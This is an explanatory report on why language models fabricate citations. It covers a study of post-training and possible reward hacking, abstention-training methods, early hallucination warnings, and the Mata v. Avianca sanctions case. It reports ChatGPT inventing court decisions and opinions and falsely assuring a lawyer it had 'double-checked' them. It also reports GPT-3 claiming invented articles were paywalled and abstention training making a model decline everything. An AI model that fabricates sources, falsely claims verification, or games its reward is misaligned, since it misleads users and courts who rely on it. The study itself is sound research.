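Software looked up the citations in legal and academic databases, and a language model with web search examined those the databases had not confirmed. A hand check found that only 12 of 20 database-confirmed citations were sound, so Naboulsi had another 6,852 confirmed citations re-examined. He reports results both with this correction and under the procedure he had registered. The figures below include the correction unless stated otherwise.

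On the questions about rarely cited works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% in the final releases. Some of the rise occurred because models began to give citations more often. The pretrained OLMo 2 gave one in 5% of its answers, and the final release did so in 76%.

Asking for citations had opposite effects on the two groups of models:

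| Estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation | Plain question | Asked for at least two citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The gap between the two changes is 47.8 percentage points, or 33.5 under the registered procedure. For the legal questions alone, it is 42.5 points. Naboulsi later added three more models, and the gap across all fifteen was 41.5 points. One of the additions, a pretrained version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, behaved like a post-trained model. Its observed fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72% when the prompt asked for citations, which Naboulsi could not explain.

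Naboulsi included a prompt for a long answer because longer answers leave room for more citations. Post-trained models fabricated citations in 45% of those answers, 28.4 percentage points less than when the prompt requested citations (12.6 points under the registered procedure), so length alone does not explain the difference. A good part of the difference comes from the models writing more citations per answer, since each one is another chance to fabricate.

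### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on the questions about rarely cited works. A correct citation exists for these works, so an answer that gives one looks reasonable, but the model has probably not stored it. If a model had learned to exploit careless raters, he expected it to fabricate most in these cases.

The results did not confirm this. With each stage of training, the odds of fabrication grew an estimated 9% more for the obscure works than for the well-known ones, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% less to 21% more, so the data are consistent with no difference. The twelve-model design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen models the chance was 83%, and the estimated growth was slightly smaller for the obscure works than for the well-known ones.

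Raters' preferences also do not explain the rise well, because most of it had already appeared after tuning on example answers, before the stages that use preferences or rewards. During that tuning the model imitates the examples, and if many of them cite sources confidently, it may learn to cite sources whether or not it has stored any. Kalai and colleagues mention a related finding by Gekhman and colleagues that tuning a model on facts new to it can lower hallucination at first and raise it later.

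Instruction-following remains a simpler explanation for the prompt's effect than reward hacking. A model that cannot look anything up can meet a request for two citations only by recalling real ones or inventing them. Naboulsi could not distinguish between the two explanations because he compared finished models and never changed the reward during training. He answers the question in his title with "possibly, but not proven".

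The measurements have weaknesses too. The study is a preprint by a single author, who also labelled all the citations used to check the judging model. That model caught 78% of the citations he had labelled as fabricated, and about a fifth of those it flagged as fabricated were not. It could not search CourtListener, so it may have accepted citations that attached a real case name to the wrong reference. The models tested have between 8 and 72 billion parameters, and none is a closed product such as ChatGPT. The contrast between pretrained and post-trained models is much better supported than any single percentage.

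### Training models to abstain

Post-training can also reduce confabulation. In an early example, OpenAI introduced InstructGPT in 2022, a version of GPT-3 tuned on example answers and human preferences. Kalai and colleagues cite InstructGPT among the evidence that preference training reduces some hallucinations, particularly conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can often recognise these errors, but an invented page number is harder to notice, so success with misconceptions may not extend to citations.

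More recent methods build the error penalty into the training reward. TruthRL, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes it, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, so answering earns more on average than abstaining when the model's confidence is above 50%. Reinforced Hesitation, from *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), trains a separate model for each size of penalty. Moon reports that at high penalties, models trained this way outscored an external confidence cut-off, while a single model that received the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it.

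A single model that follows any requested threshold would be more practical, since a casual question and a court filing call for different levels of caution. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) aims to train such a model with a rescaled version of the same scoring rule. At a threshold of 85%, a correct answer scores 0.15, an error scores −0.85 and an abstention scores 0. The paper cautions that this incentive does not ensure that the model knows its own chance of being right. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* reports that its own method achieves competitive results and leaves general abilities largely intact. Moon had less success with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. After training at four thresholds, the model answered less as the threshold rose, but it failed a test Moon had specified in advance, mainly because its decisions often disagreed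 with the rule it had been trained on.

All of these methods are limited by models' poor ability to judge what they know. *CalibraRL* (2026) examined a model that answers using retrieved documents and found that many of its wrong answers came with a confidence above 80%. A reward based only on correctness treats these confident errors the same as hesitant ones, so the method also penalises the gap between confidence and correctness. Training can also make a model too cautious. Moon cites work by Che and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with an abstention option led a model to decline everything.

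These methods mostly teach a model to decline a whole question. A model drafting a brief would have to leave out one citation, note the omission, and continue with the argument. Success on short factual questions is encouraging but does not show that a model can do this.

### Inability and incentive

A model cannot recall a reference it never stored, and the bound on pretrained models implies that some such gaps will produce errors. This lack of knowledge does not explain why the model writes a citation anyway, because the same model can often be made to stop. In Naboulsi's experiment, the prompt favoring uncertainty over a wrong citation cut the share of answers containing any citation from 68% to 32%. Moon's single line about abstaining had an even larger effect.

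Those results favour the incentive account, at least for the default behaviour of a model that nobody has told to be cautious, but they do not make it a complete explanation. When Moon's models were allowed to abstain, they declined nearly every question, though they got 35% to 61% right when forced to answer. They could not abstain selectively, which is partly a failure of ability.

The scoring argument also has stronger support than the reward-hacking hypothesis. Right-or-wrong grading favours guessing as a matter of arithmetic, and most of the leading tests grade that way. It is harder to say how much of a finished model's confabulation comes from such grading, since the 2025 paper does not compare models trained under the two scoring rules. For citations, imitating example answers and following the prompt could account for most of what Naboulsi observed, without any contribution from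 careless raters.

A direct test would train two copies of the same pretrained model, one with a reward that checks whether each citation exists and one without that check. Naboulsi says the natural next study is to change the reward experimentally. He also recommends that developers check that citations exist whenever they reward them, which makes sense under either explanation.

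## What was documented before the first court case

On 1 March 2023, the plaintiff's lawyers in Mata v. Avianca filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. By then, warnings about language models had been in print for years. Most were about models making false statements, and a smaller, later group was about models inventing sources. A lawyer also needed to know that the invented sources could include court decisions.

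### Research on translation and summaries

Early research on hallucination in language technology dealt with programs that rewrite a given text, such as machine translation systems. Anyone who reads both languages can see when a translation has no basis in the original. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) cites a 2018 study by Lee and colleagues, who observed that a hallucinating system keeps attending to the same few words of the source sentence.

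In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Microsoft researchers Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt studied "detached" translations, which are unrelated to the source sentence, and "oscillatory" ones, which repeat a phrase over and over. They produced both by adding particular kinds of faulty sentence pairs to the training text. They also described how hallucinations multiply when developers train one system on translations generated by another.

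The best-known early measurement of confabulation comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (May 2020). Maynez, Narayan and two Google colleagues had four systems summarise 500 BBC news articles in one sentence each. Three trained annotators compared every summary with its article and marked words that the article did not support. Depending on the system, 73% to 79% of the summaries contained words that all three marked as unsupported.

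Most of the unsupported material was new information rather than a distortion of something in the article. Annotators checked these additions against outside sources such as Wikipedia and Google and found that more than 90% were wrong. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A system summarised it as the election of "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" as mayor. The invented first name and party are both plausible in a British political story.

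The systems scored 73% to 79%, but the BBC journalists' own summaries scored 76.9% on the same measure, because journalists often add true background that the article leaves out. Distortions of the article's content, a fairer comparison, appeared in about 7% of the journalists' summaries and 17% to 20% of the systems'.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) reports a lower figure from Falke and colleagues, who found hallucinated content in 25% of the summaries from three recent systems. The survey also helps explain how developers could overlook the problem. They usually graded summaries with ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person, so a summary with a lot of invented content can still score well.

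The readers of this work were mainly language technology researchers. It also dealt with errors that a user could find by rereading the source document, but someone who asks a chatbot for case law has no such document to check the answer against.

### GPT-3 and BlenderBot

MIT Technology Review published a warning for general readers on 22 August 2020, three months after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis gave the model the openings of short stories and examined how it continued them. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests.

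In one story, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In another, it had a defence lawyer with stained trousers wear a bathing suit to court. When Marcus and Davis turned the juice story into a multiple-choice question, GPT-3 answered correctly, but they pointed out that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. Summers-Stay compared GPT-3 to an improvising actor who never breaks character and will "just fake it" when he doesn't know something.

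Marcus and Davis acknowledged that their sample was small, and they published no examples in which they asked the model for a source. But they warned plainly that fluent output may be false, and they did so in a widely read magazine. Marcus had made a similar criticism of GPT-2, the previous model, in February 2020.

AI companies made the same point about their own models. On 16 July 2021, Facebook (now Meta) released a chatbot that could search the internet. The announcement, Facebook AI's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021), states that GPT-3 and the company's first BlenderBot "infamously hallucinate knowledge", meaning that they confidently make false statements. The word "infamously" suggests that AI researchers already took the weakness for granted.

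Facebook AI's new BlenderBot wrote its own search queries and used the results in its replies. In the company's tests, this reduced hallucinations from 9.1% to 3.0%. Facebook AI conceded that some remained and that a damaging or deceptive hallucination could cause real-world harm. Engadget's *Facebook’s BlenderBot chat AI* reported the problem to general technology readers and compared the first BlenderBot's behaviour to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know little about a subject to overrate their knowledge of it.

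### TruthfulQA

In September 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans, researchers at Oxford and OpenAI, published *TruthfulQA*, a test of how often language models repeat popular falsehoods. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common false belief, in 38 categories including health, law and finance. They tested a first batch on GPT-3, dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly and kept 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model.

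An answer counts as true if it contains no false statement, so "No comment" passes. Because a model could get a perfect score by never answering, the researchers also judged whether each answer was informative. For comparison, one person with internet access answered 250 of the questions, with a suggested time of two minutes for each.

| Share of answers | GPT-3, with the most successful prompt | Human |
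|---|---|---|
| True | 58% | 94% |
| True and informative | 21% | 87% |
| False and informative | 42% | 6% |

Lin and colleagues designed the questions to make GPT-3 answer wrongly, so these figures do not measure its general error rate. The human score comes from a single person. But the gap is too large for either fact to explain. Larger models generally did worse, and the largest model in one openly available family was 17% less truthful than a version one sixtieth its size. One explanation is that a larger model learns its training text better, including the misconceptions in it.

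Some of the questions were about law. When asked which relative a person may not marry in California, GPT-3 answered "your first cousin", although California allows such marriages. The answer repeated a popular misconception, and the test did not ask for citations. Lin and colleagues wrote that legal advice demands high accuracy. One of their concerns was that people might avoid using models for it until someone had shown them to be reliable, but the lawyers in Mata used one before then.

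### Galactica

The warnings became more specific in November 2022, when Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists. Meta had trained it on data that included 48 million papers, textbooks and other documents, with special markers around each reference so that users could ask it to cite a source for a passage.

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) measured how often their language model, Galactica, supplied the right citation. They used three sets of questions: 644 machine-learning methods and datasets, each to be matched to the paper that introduced it; 110 concepts from other fields; and 1,869 passages from papers with the reference removed. The table gives the results for the largest Galactica model and for the most accurate of three search tools on each set.

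| Test | Galactica, largest model | Most accurate search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning methods and datasets | 51.9% | 30.9% |
| Concepts from other fields | 69.1% | 17.3% |
| Passages with the reference removed | 36.6% | 8.2% |

Taylor and colleagues presented this as a success, and Galactica was more accurate than the search tools. But a search tool's wrong answers are still real papers from its index, while Galactica writes its answer and can produce a paper that does not exist. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these two kinds of error. Taylor and colleagues did warn that models may blend pieces of information together, and that developers need a way to verify output before they use language models in finished products.

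Galactica also scored 26% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, against 21% for a general model trained largely on web text. Taylor and colleagues concluded that poor training data could not be the only reason models did badly on the test.

Meta opened a public demonstration on 15 November 2022, and scientists began testing it at once. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, found that it cited non-existent papers. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reported on 17 November that he expected such text to get into real scientific submissions and be hard to detect. He also predicted that researchers would receive citations for papers they had never written, and that other authors would copy the false references into their own work. Something close to this later happened in the courts.

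Other tests found different errors. Marcus said 85% of an encyclopaedia-style article Galactica wrote about him was incorrect. In *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, researchers described asking Galactica to explain concepts from their own fields. It used the right vocabulary but confused related algorithms. They argued that an explanation is of no use to a learner if only an expert can check it.

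Meta took the Galactica demonstration down on 17 November. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, defended Galactica as a convenience, like a driving assistant, that would not replace scientists' own thinking. A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat in *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that the company had withdrawn it to avoid misleading people. She added that people had expected a product for writing their papers, although Meta had meant it as a research project.

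The Decoder also mentions a March 2022 paper in which Emily Bender and Chirag Shah criticised plans to use language models as search engines. They argued that people looking for information need a system to do more than match or generate an answer.

### ChatGPT's release notice

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two weeks after the Galactica demonstration ended. According to VentureBeat, the company disclosed in its launch-day announcement that the chatbot could give plausible but false answers, and described fixing this as "challenging".

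Meta and OpenAI had released systems with the same weakness, but Meta took its demo down after three days, while OpenAI kept ChatGPT open. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Many of them had probably never seen the announcement, let alone the earlier research. The warning VentureBeat describes was about false answers in general, so readers would have had to work out that it also applied to citations.

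### Reports of invented references

Users soon discovered the problem themselves. Phil Davis (2023) described one test in *Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?*, published on 13 January 2023 on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog for people who work in scholarly publishing. He asked ChatGPT whether tweets about scientific articles increase the articles' citations, a subject he had studied since graduate school. ChatGPT replied that a study by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had found an average of 9% more citations for tweeted articles.

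Davis did not recognise the study. He searched for about 20 minutes, then asked an editor at Science, the association's journal, who had not heard of it either. When he asked ChatGPT for the source, it replied that it was sorry but could find no such study. Although Davis knew the literature and had a contact at the supposed publisher, checking the claim took him far longer than ChatGPT had taken to write it.

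Readers reported further cases in the comments under his article. One reader's husband, an academic, had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a book on a reading list, and the couple could not find the resulting quotation in the book. On 14 January a commenter suggested that requiring ChatGPT to include references might have prevented the error. A few hours later another commenter, Natan Slifkin, wrote that it had given him references to several scientific papers that did not exist. When he asked whether it had made them up, it answered that it never did so.

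Slifkin's experience fits Naboulsi's later finding that post-trained models fabricate more when a user asks for citations. It also showed, six weeks before the Mata filing, that asking ChatGPT whether its sources are real does not verify them.

Smith (2023) gave another example in *Why does ChatGPT constantly lie?*, published in his economics newsletter on 30 January. A friend had asked ChatGPT to argue against wage boards, official bodies that set minimum pay for an industry. ChatGPT quoted the economist Arin Dube as an opponent, citing an article he had supposedly written for Bloomberg. The quotation was invented, Dube had never written for Bloomberg, and he supports wage boards. The same request to Perplexity AI, another AI service, produced even more false claims.

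Smith called the invention of sources a "well-known tendency" and suggested searching Twitter for "none of these papers exist" to see more examples. He decided not to use ChatGPT for his articles because checking every detail would take longer than writing them himself. So by the end of January, people who followed the technology closely knew about the problem, though this does not show how many ordinary users did.

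*GPT-3 is hallucinating again*, an undated blog post, describes a researcher's similar experience. GPT-3 gave him five references on supervision agreements at universities, with digital identifiers that led nowhere. One article was supposedly in a 2005 issue of *Studies in Higher Education*, but he checked the issue and found no such article or author. When he objected, GPT-3 replied that the articles were behind a paywall. He expected a quick repair, "as it is an easy thing to fix".

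In March 2023 two Duke University librarians, Hannah Rozear and Sarah Park, warned students about false references. According to Hackaday's *ChatGPT V. The Legal System* (2023), they advised against using ChatGPT to summarise a source or write a literature review, but considered it useful for finding leads and suitable library databases. Their warning came after the Mata brief, which is dated 1 March 2023.

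### What lawyers could have known

None of the warnings described here from before March 2023 mentions an invented court decision, and none was written for lawyers. A bar association, law librarian or legal publisher may still have warned lawyers. The researchers and bloggers who documented the problem were not surveying legal publications, so they could have missed such a warning.

At least one other profession had specific guidance by then. In a comment posted on 19 January 2023 on the Scholarly Kitchen article, Chris Zielinski reported that the World Association of Medical Editors had just issued recommendations on chatbots. The recommendations made authors responsible for the accuracy of any material a chatbot contributed to a paper and for properly attributing its sources.

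A lawyer who had read any of the January reports could have inferred that ChatGPT, which could invent a study and name a respected association as its publisher, could also invent a decision and attribute it to a federal court. The general warnings were much easier to come across but gave less reason to suspect a detailed citation. Someone who knows only that a chatbot makes mistakes may expect it to misstate a case but still assume the case exists.

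| Date | Source | What it documented | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Lee and colleagues | False statements in machine translation | Researchers |
| May 2020 | Maynez and colleagues | False statements in news summaries | Researchers |
| 22 August 2020 | Marcus and Davis | False and nonsensical output from GPT-3 | General readers interested in technology |
| April 2021 | Raunak and colleagues | Translations unrelated to the source sentence | Researchers |
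| 16 July 2021 | Facebook AI | False statements by GPT-3 and the first BlenderBot | Developers; technology readers through Engadget |
| September 2021 | Lin and colleagues | Popular misconceptions, including some about law | Researchers |
| February 2022 | *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* | False statements across several uses | Researchers |
| 17 November 2022 | Michael Black, in The Decoder | Invented scientific papers from Galactica | Scientists and technology readers |
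| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI's announcement, as VentureBeat describes it | Plausible but false answers from ChatGPT | People who read the announcement |
| 13 January 2023 | Phil Davis | An invented study from ChatGPT | Scholarly publishers and librarians |
| 14 January 2023 | Natan Slifkin's comment on the same article | Invented papers, and a false assurance that they were real | Scholarly publishers and librarians |
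| 30 January 2023 | Smith | An invented quotation and newspaper article | Readers of an economics newsletter |
| 1 March 2023 | The brief in Mata v. Avianca | Invented court decisions | The court and the opposing lawyers |
| March 2023 | Rozear and Park, as Hackaday describes them | Invented references in academic work | Students |

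## Mata v. Avianca step by step

Mata's lawyers filed the brief of 1 March 2023 to try to save his lawsuit over an injured knee. The fullest account of what followed is Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (22 June 2023; 678 F. Supp. 3d 443). It draws on the lawyers' sworn statements and the judge's questioning of them at a hearing.

### The claim and the time limit

Roberto Mata said that an Avianca employee hit his left knee with a metal serving cart on a flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives an injured passenger two years to sue, so Mata's deadline was 28 August 2021. He first sued in July 2020, but Avianca had filed for bankruptcy that May, which automatically halted lawsuits against it. After Avianca emerged from bankruptcy, the two sides agreed to drop the suit. Mata filed a new one in a New York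 state court on 2 February 2022, about five months after the deadline. Avianca moved the case to the federal court in Manhattan and, in January 2023, asked Judge Castel to dismiss it because it was filed too late.

Mata's lawyers replied that New York's three-year limit for negligence claims applied instead of the treaty's two-year limit. They also argued that Avianca's bankruptcy had "tolled", or paused, the treaty's limit.

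Real precedent was against them on both points. In a separate order, also issued on 22 June, Castel cited a 2021 appeal decision that the treaty overrides state law. He also followed Ireland v. AMR Corp., a 2014 ruling in which another New York federal judge rejected the same bankruptcy argument and called the question fairly well settled. A lawyer who asked for cases supporting the argument may therefore have been asking for cases that did not exist.

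### Why the lawyer turned to ChatGPT

Steven Schwartz, of the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, had handled Mata's claim from the start. He could not practise in the Manhattan federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca became the lawyer of record while Schwartz kept doing the legal work. Schwartz had practised for about 30 years, but only in state courts, and the bankruptcy question was new to him.

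The firm subscribed to a research service called Fastcase, but not to Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases. Schwartz tried Fastcase first and found that the firm's account gave little access to federal cases. He then turned to ChatGPT. In a declaration of 6 June 2023, quoted at length in *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he explained that he had heard about ChatGPT from his college-aged children and from articles. He took it for a highly sophisticated search engine, which might return irrelevant cases but would not normally invent them.

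His first prompt told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant". ChatGPT gave a general answer that cited no cases. He then entered prompts such as "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT supplied invented ones. None of the prompts Castel quotes asked whether courts had rejected the argument.

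Schwartz also asked for the decisions themselves. Each time, ChatGPT returned text it labeled a "brief excerpt", with a case heading, legal analysis and further citations. He assumed the program was picking out the passages relevant to his search.

### The brief

The ten-page brief, LoDuca's *Affirmation in Opposition* (2023), cites seven invented decisions. LoDuca signed it under penalty of perjury, although Schwartz had written it.

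The bankruptcy argument depended on three of these decisions, each supporting the one before. The brief quotes at length from "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeal court in Atlanta. The quoted passage relies on "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines", supposedly decided by the same court in 2008. A long quotation from Zicherman cites "Miller v. United Airlines", supposedly a 1999 decision of the Second Circuit in New York. Together, the citations made it seem that two appeal courts had agreed on the point for twenty years.

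At least one mistake was visible without any research. The brief attributes "Peterson v. Iran Air" to the federal court for the District of Columbia, then says the plaintiff had filed "in state court in Washington". The city of Washington is not in a state, and ChatGPT seems to have confused it with Washington State.

### The airline's reply and the order to produce the cases

Avianca's lawyers replied on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support the points for which the brief cited them. The software developer Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, quotes them as finding no case like Varghese, or even one "bearing any resemblance to it". The Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines they found was a real 1996 Supreme Court decision, but it did not deal with the time limit. The lawyers listed seven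 missing decisions with their names in quotation marks, but did not say outright that someone had made them up.

Mata's lawyers did not withdraw or explain the brief. Castel looked for the cases himself and could not find several of them. On 11 and 12 April he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions and warned that he would otherwise dismiss the lawsuit.

LoDuca asked for another week, saying he was "out of the office on vacation". He later admitted that Schwartz was the one on vacation. Castel granted the extra week, and later found that LoDuca had lied and that the lie had helped to hide Schwartz's role.

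### The invented opinions

On 25 April LoDuca filed an affidavit that Schwartz had prepared, with eight decisions attached. Schwartz had found two on Fastcase and obtained the other six by asking ChatGPT for copies. LoDuca stated in the affidavit that the texts might be incomplete and contained "only what is made available by online database", but he did not name the database. Willison noticed that five of the attachments still showed a down arrow from ChatGPT's screen. LoDuca also stated, without explanation, that he could not find Zicherman, the decision that Varghese relied on.

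The Varghese text resembles a court opinion at first glance. It has a docket number (the court's file number), a panel of three real judges and many citations. But its details belonged to other cases:

| Detail in the Varghese text | What Castel found |
|---|---|
| Docket number 18-13694 | The number of Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General |
| 925 F.3d 1339 | A page within J.D. v. Azar, a decision of a different appeal court |
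| Judge Patrick Higginbotham, as a member of the panel | A senior judge of the Fifth Circuit, not the Eleventh |
| "Zaunbrecher v. Transocean", 772 F.3d 1278 | A page within Witt v. Metropolitan Life |
| *In re Rimstat*, cited on bankruptcy | A real decision about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct |

The story in the opinion is also inconsistent. It begins as a claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese. The plaintiff then becomes Anish Varghese, whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight from Bangkok. He files for one type of bankruptcy but is later described as being in another. The text breaks off without a conclusion, and Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

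The other opinions had similar faults. The attached version of the Iran Air case, now spelled "Petersen", cites itself as a precedent. It also rejects the argument that Washington's state courts could hear such a claim, calling it "unavailing", although the brief had cited the case for the opposite view. Miller describes a 1992 United Airlines bankruptcy, but Castel found no public record of it.

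### Asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real

Castel asked the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit about Varghese. The clerk replied that no party of that name had appeared before the court since its electronic filing system began in 2010. On 4 May, in his *Order to Show Cause*, Castel (2023) described an "unprecedented circumstance" and ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned.

Three weeks later, Schwartz (2023) admitted to the court in *Affidavit* that ChatGPT had supplied the cases and stated that it had "assured the reliability of its content". He attached screenshots, which the AI Incident Database transcribes. When Schwartz asked whether Varghese was a real case, ChatGPT answered that it was. When he asked for its source, ChatGPT apologised for earlier confusion and stated that, "upon double-checking", the case did exist and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis. He then asked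 whether the other cases were fake, and ChatGPT answered that they were real and in the same databases.

As Willison points out, ChatGPT had not double-checked anything and could not have done so. It generated the assurance the same way it had generated the citation, by producing a likely continuation of the conversation. A claim to have checked was likely because people often reply that way when asked whether they are sure.

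A check is informative only if it tends to give different results for real and invented cases. In terms of odds,

odds that a case is real after a "yes" = odds before × P(yes | real) ÷ P(yes | invented)

Suppose, with made-up figures, that half of a model's citations are real and that, when asked whether each case is real, it says "yes" for 98% of the real ones and 95% of the invented ones. A "yes" then raises the chance that a case is real from 50% to only 51%. If a database search finds 98% of the real cases and wrongly matches 1% of the invented ones, a match raises the chance to 99%. Nobody measured the actual rates for the version of ChatGPT that Schwartz used. When Willison asked ChatGPT for a summary of Varghese on 27 May, it sometimes wrote a realistic one and sometimes replied that it could find no such case. A denial may therefore be a useful warning, even though a "yes" is weak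 evidence that a case exists.

Asking ChatGPT for copies of the opinions had the same weakness. The six long documents looked like much stronger evidence than a "yes", but they came from the program that had invented the citations. In January, Natan Slifkin had already described a false assurance from ChatGPT about scientific papers.

The assurance probably didn't mislead Schwartz, either. His affidavit of 25 May gave no date for the screenshots but suggested that he had asked ChatGPT before filing the cases. In his declaration of 6 June, he said he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already suspected that Varghese was fake. On that account, ChatGPT's answer confirmed his suspicion because it contradicted what the court and Avianca's lawyers had told him. Castel treated the change of story as evidence of bad faith.

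### The hearing

Castel's second *Order to Show Cause* (2023), issued on 26 May, extended the proceedings to Schwartz and the firm. Castel also asked in it about a false notarization, because the notary's statement on the April affidavit was dated January.

The hearing on 8 June lasted nearly two hours. According to Weiser and Schweber's *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself* (2023), close to 70 people filled the courtroom. LoDuca admitted that he had read none of the cases in the brief and had done nothing to make sure they existed. Schwartz said he was deeply remorseful and had "continued to be duped by ChatGPT".

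Castel did not accept all of this. Schwartz had sworn in May that he used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, but at the hearing he conceded that, apart from a failed attempt to use Fastcase, ChatGPT had been his only source. He also claimed that until 4 May he could not imagine ChatGPT inventing several cases. Castel rejected that claim because Schwartz had read Avianca's reply, had understood from the April orders that the court could not find the cases, and had searched for Varghese and Zicherman himself without finding either.

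Willison had suspected that Schwartz submitted the six opinions as a deliberate cover-up. He had found it surprisingly hard to make ChatGPT expand the Varghese citation into a full case without obvious warnings, though he acknowledged the program might have changed since the winter. Castel made a narrower finding, that Schwartz had "consciously avoided" the truth, meaning he was aware of a high probability that the cases did not exist and chose not to confirm it. The law can treat this as equivalent to knowledge.

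### Where the error could have been stopped

| Date in 2023 | Who could have stopped it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March | Schwartz, the user | He had only ChatGPT's excerpts, but he quoted from them in the brief |
| 1 March | LoDuca, the signing colleague | He read the brief for style and grammar and trusted a colleague of more than 25 years |
| 15 March | Avianca's lawyers, the opponent | They searched for the cases and told the court that seven were missing |
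| After 15 March | LoDuca and Schwartz | LoDuca forwarded the reply without reading it; Schwartz read it and supposed that the cases might be unpublished or hard to access |
| 11–12 April | Castel, the court | He ordered copies after his own search failed |
| 25 April | Schwartz and LoDuca | Schwartz went back to ChatGPT for the copies; LoDuca signed the affidavit, apparently without asking a question |
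| 4 May | Castel | He confirmed with the Eleventh Circuit's clerk that Varghese was fake and began sanctions proceedings |

The searches that exposed the cases all used court records or legal databases, which Schwartz could also have searched. He testified that he knew of free websites that retrieve decisions by citation, and that he had looked for Varghese and "couldn't find it". His testimony leaves unclear whether he looked before the March brief or before the April affidavit. Castel noted that, either way, Schwartz had made a submission to the court without disclosing the failed search. Schwartz later acknowledged that he could have gone to a bar association library, which would have had Westlaw and LexisNexis.

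### What Castel punished

The court fined the lawyers for submitting fake cases and then standing by them. Castel's opinion begins by stating that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for assistance, and Rule 11, which he applied, does not mention chatbots. The fine is still often described as a penalty for using ChatGPT, as in Lee's (2023) headline, *$5000 Fine for Lawyers Using ChatGPT to Sue Avianca*. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* is more accurate, describing a penalty for submitting fake cases "and then standing by the research".

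Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, so the law required him to find that each lawyer had acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. If Avianca had asked for sanctions under Rule 11, the lawyers would have had 21 days to withdraw the brief, but the court could then have punished them for unreasonable conduct without finding bad faith.

He found that LoDuca had violated the rule twice, first by signing the March brief without making any inquiry into the cases and then by swearing to the April affidavit without a basis. LoDuca's lie about the vacation was further evidence of bad faith. Schwartz's violation concerned the April affidavit, which did not disclose that he had been unable to find Varghese. His failure to disclose in it that he had relied on ChatGPT and his misleading statements in May and June also counted against him. The firm shared responsibility because Rule 11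 holds a law firm liable for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional.

The lawyers' persistence weighed heavily with Castel, who wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had come clean soon after Avianca's reply or after his April orders. They never wrote to the court to withdraw the brief. Castel also punished the filing itself, since LoDuca's first violation was complete when he signed and filed the brief.

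Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty, payable to the court, for which the two lawyers and their firm were jointly liable. Avianca had not asked for its legal costs. Castel took into account the lawyers' remorse, their clean disciplinary records, the publicity they had already received and the training their firm had arranged. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge falsely credited with one of the six fake opinions, enclosing the sanctions ruling and a transcript of the hearing. Each judge's letter had to include the fake opinion attributed to him or her. Castel did not require an apology, because he considered a compelled apology insincere. The lawyers apologised anyway on 5 July, in letters to Mata and seven judges, according to Law360.

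Castel dismissed Mata's case on the same day he imposed the sanctions. He dismissed it because the claim was too late under real precedent, not to punish the use of fake cases.

The fake cases also spread beyond the original filings. The lawyers Schwartz and the firm hired for the sanctions proceedings accidentally listed three of them as authorities in a draft they filed, then quickly corrected it. Castel attached the Varghese text to his ruling with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis at first imported the full text anyway and added links to the citations inside it. Within days, both replaced it with an image.

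## What newer models and search tools changed

OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT several times since Schwartz used it in early 2023. Legal publishers now sell AI research tools that look up real documents before they answer. A citation from a recent model is less likely to be invented than one from a 2023 model, but newer models still invent some, and a tool that finds a real case can misdescribe it.

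### Eight versions of ChatGPT

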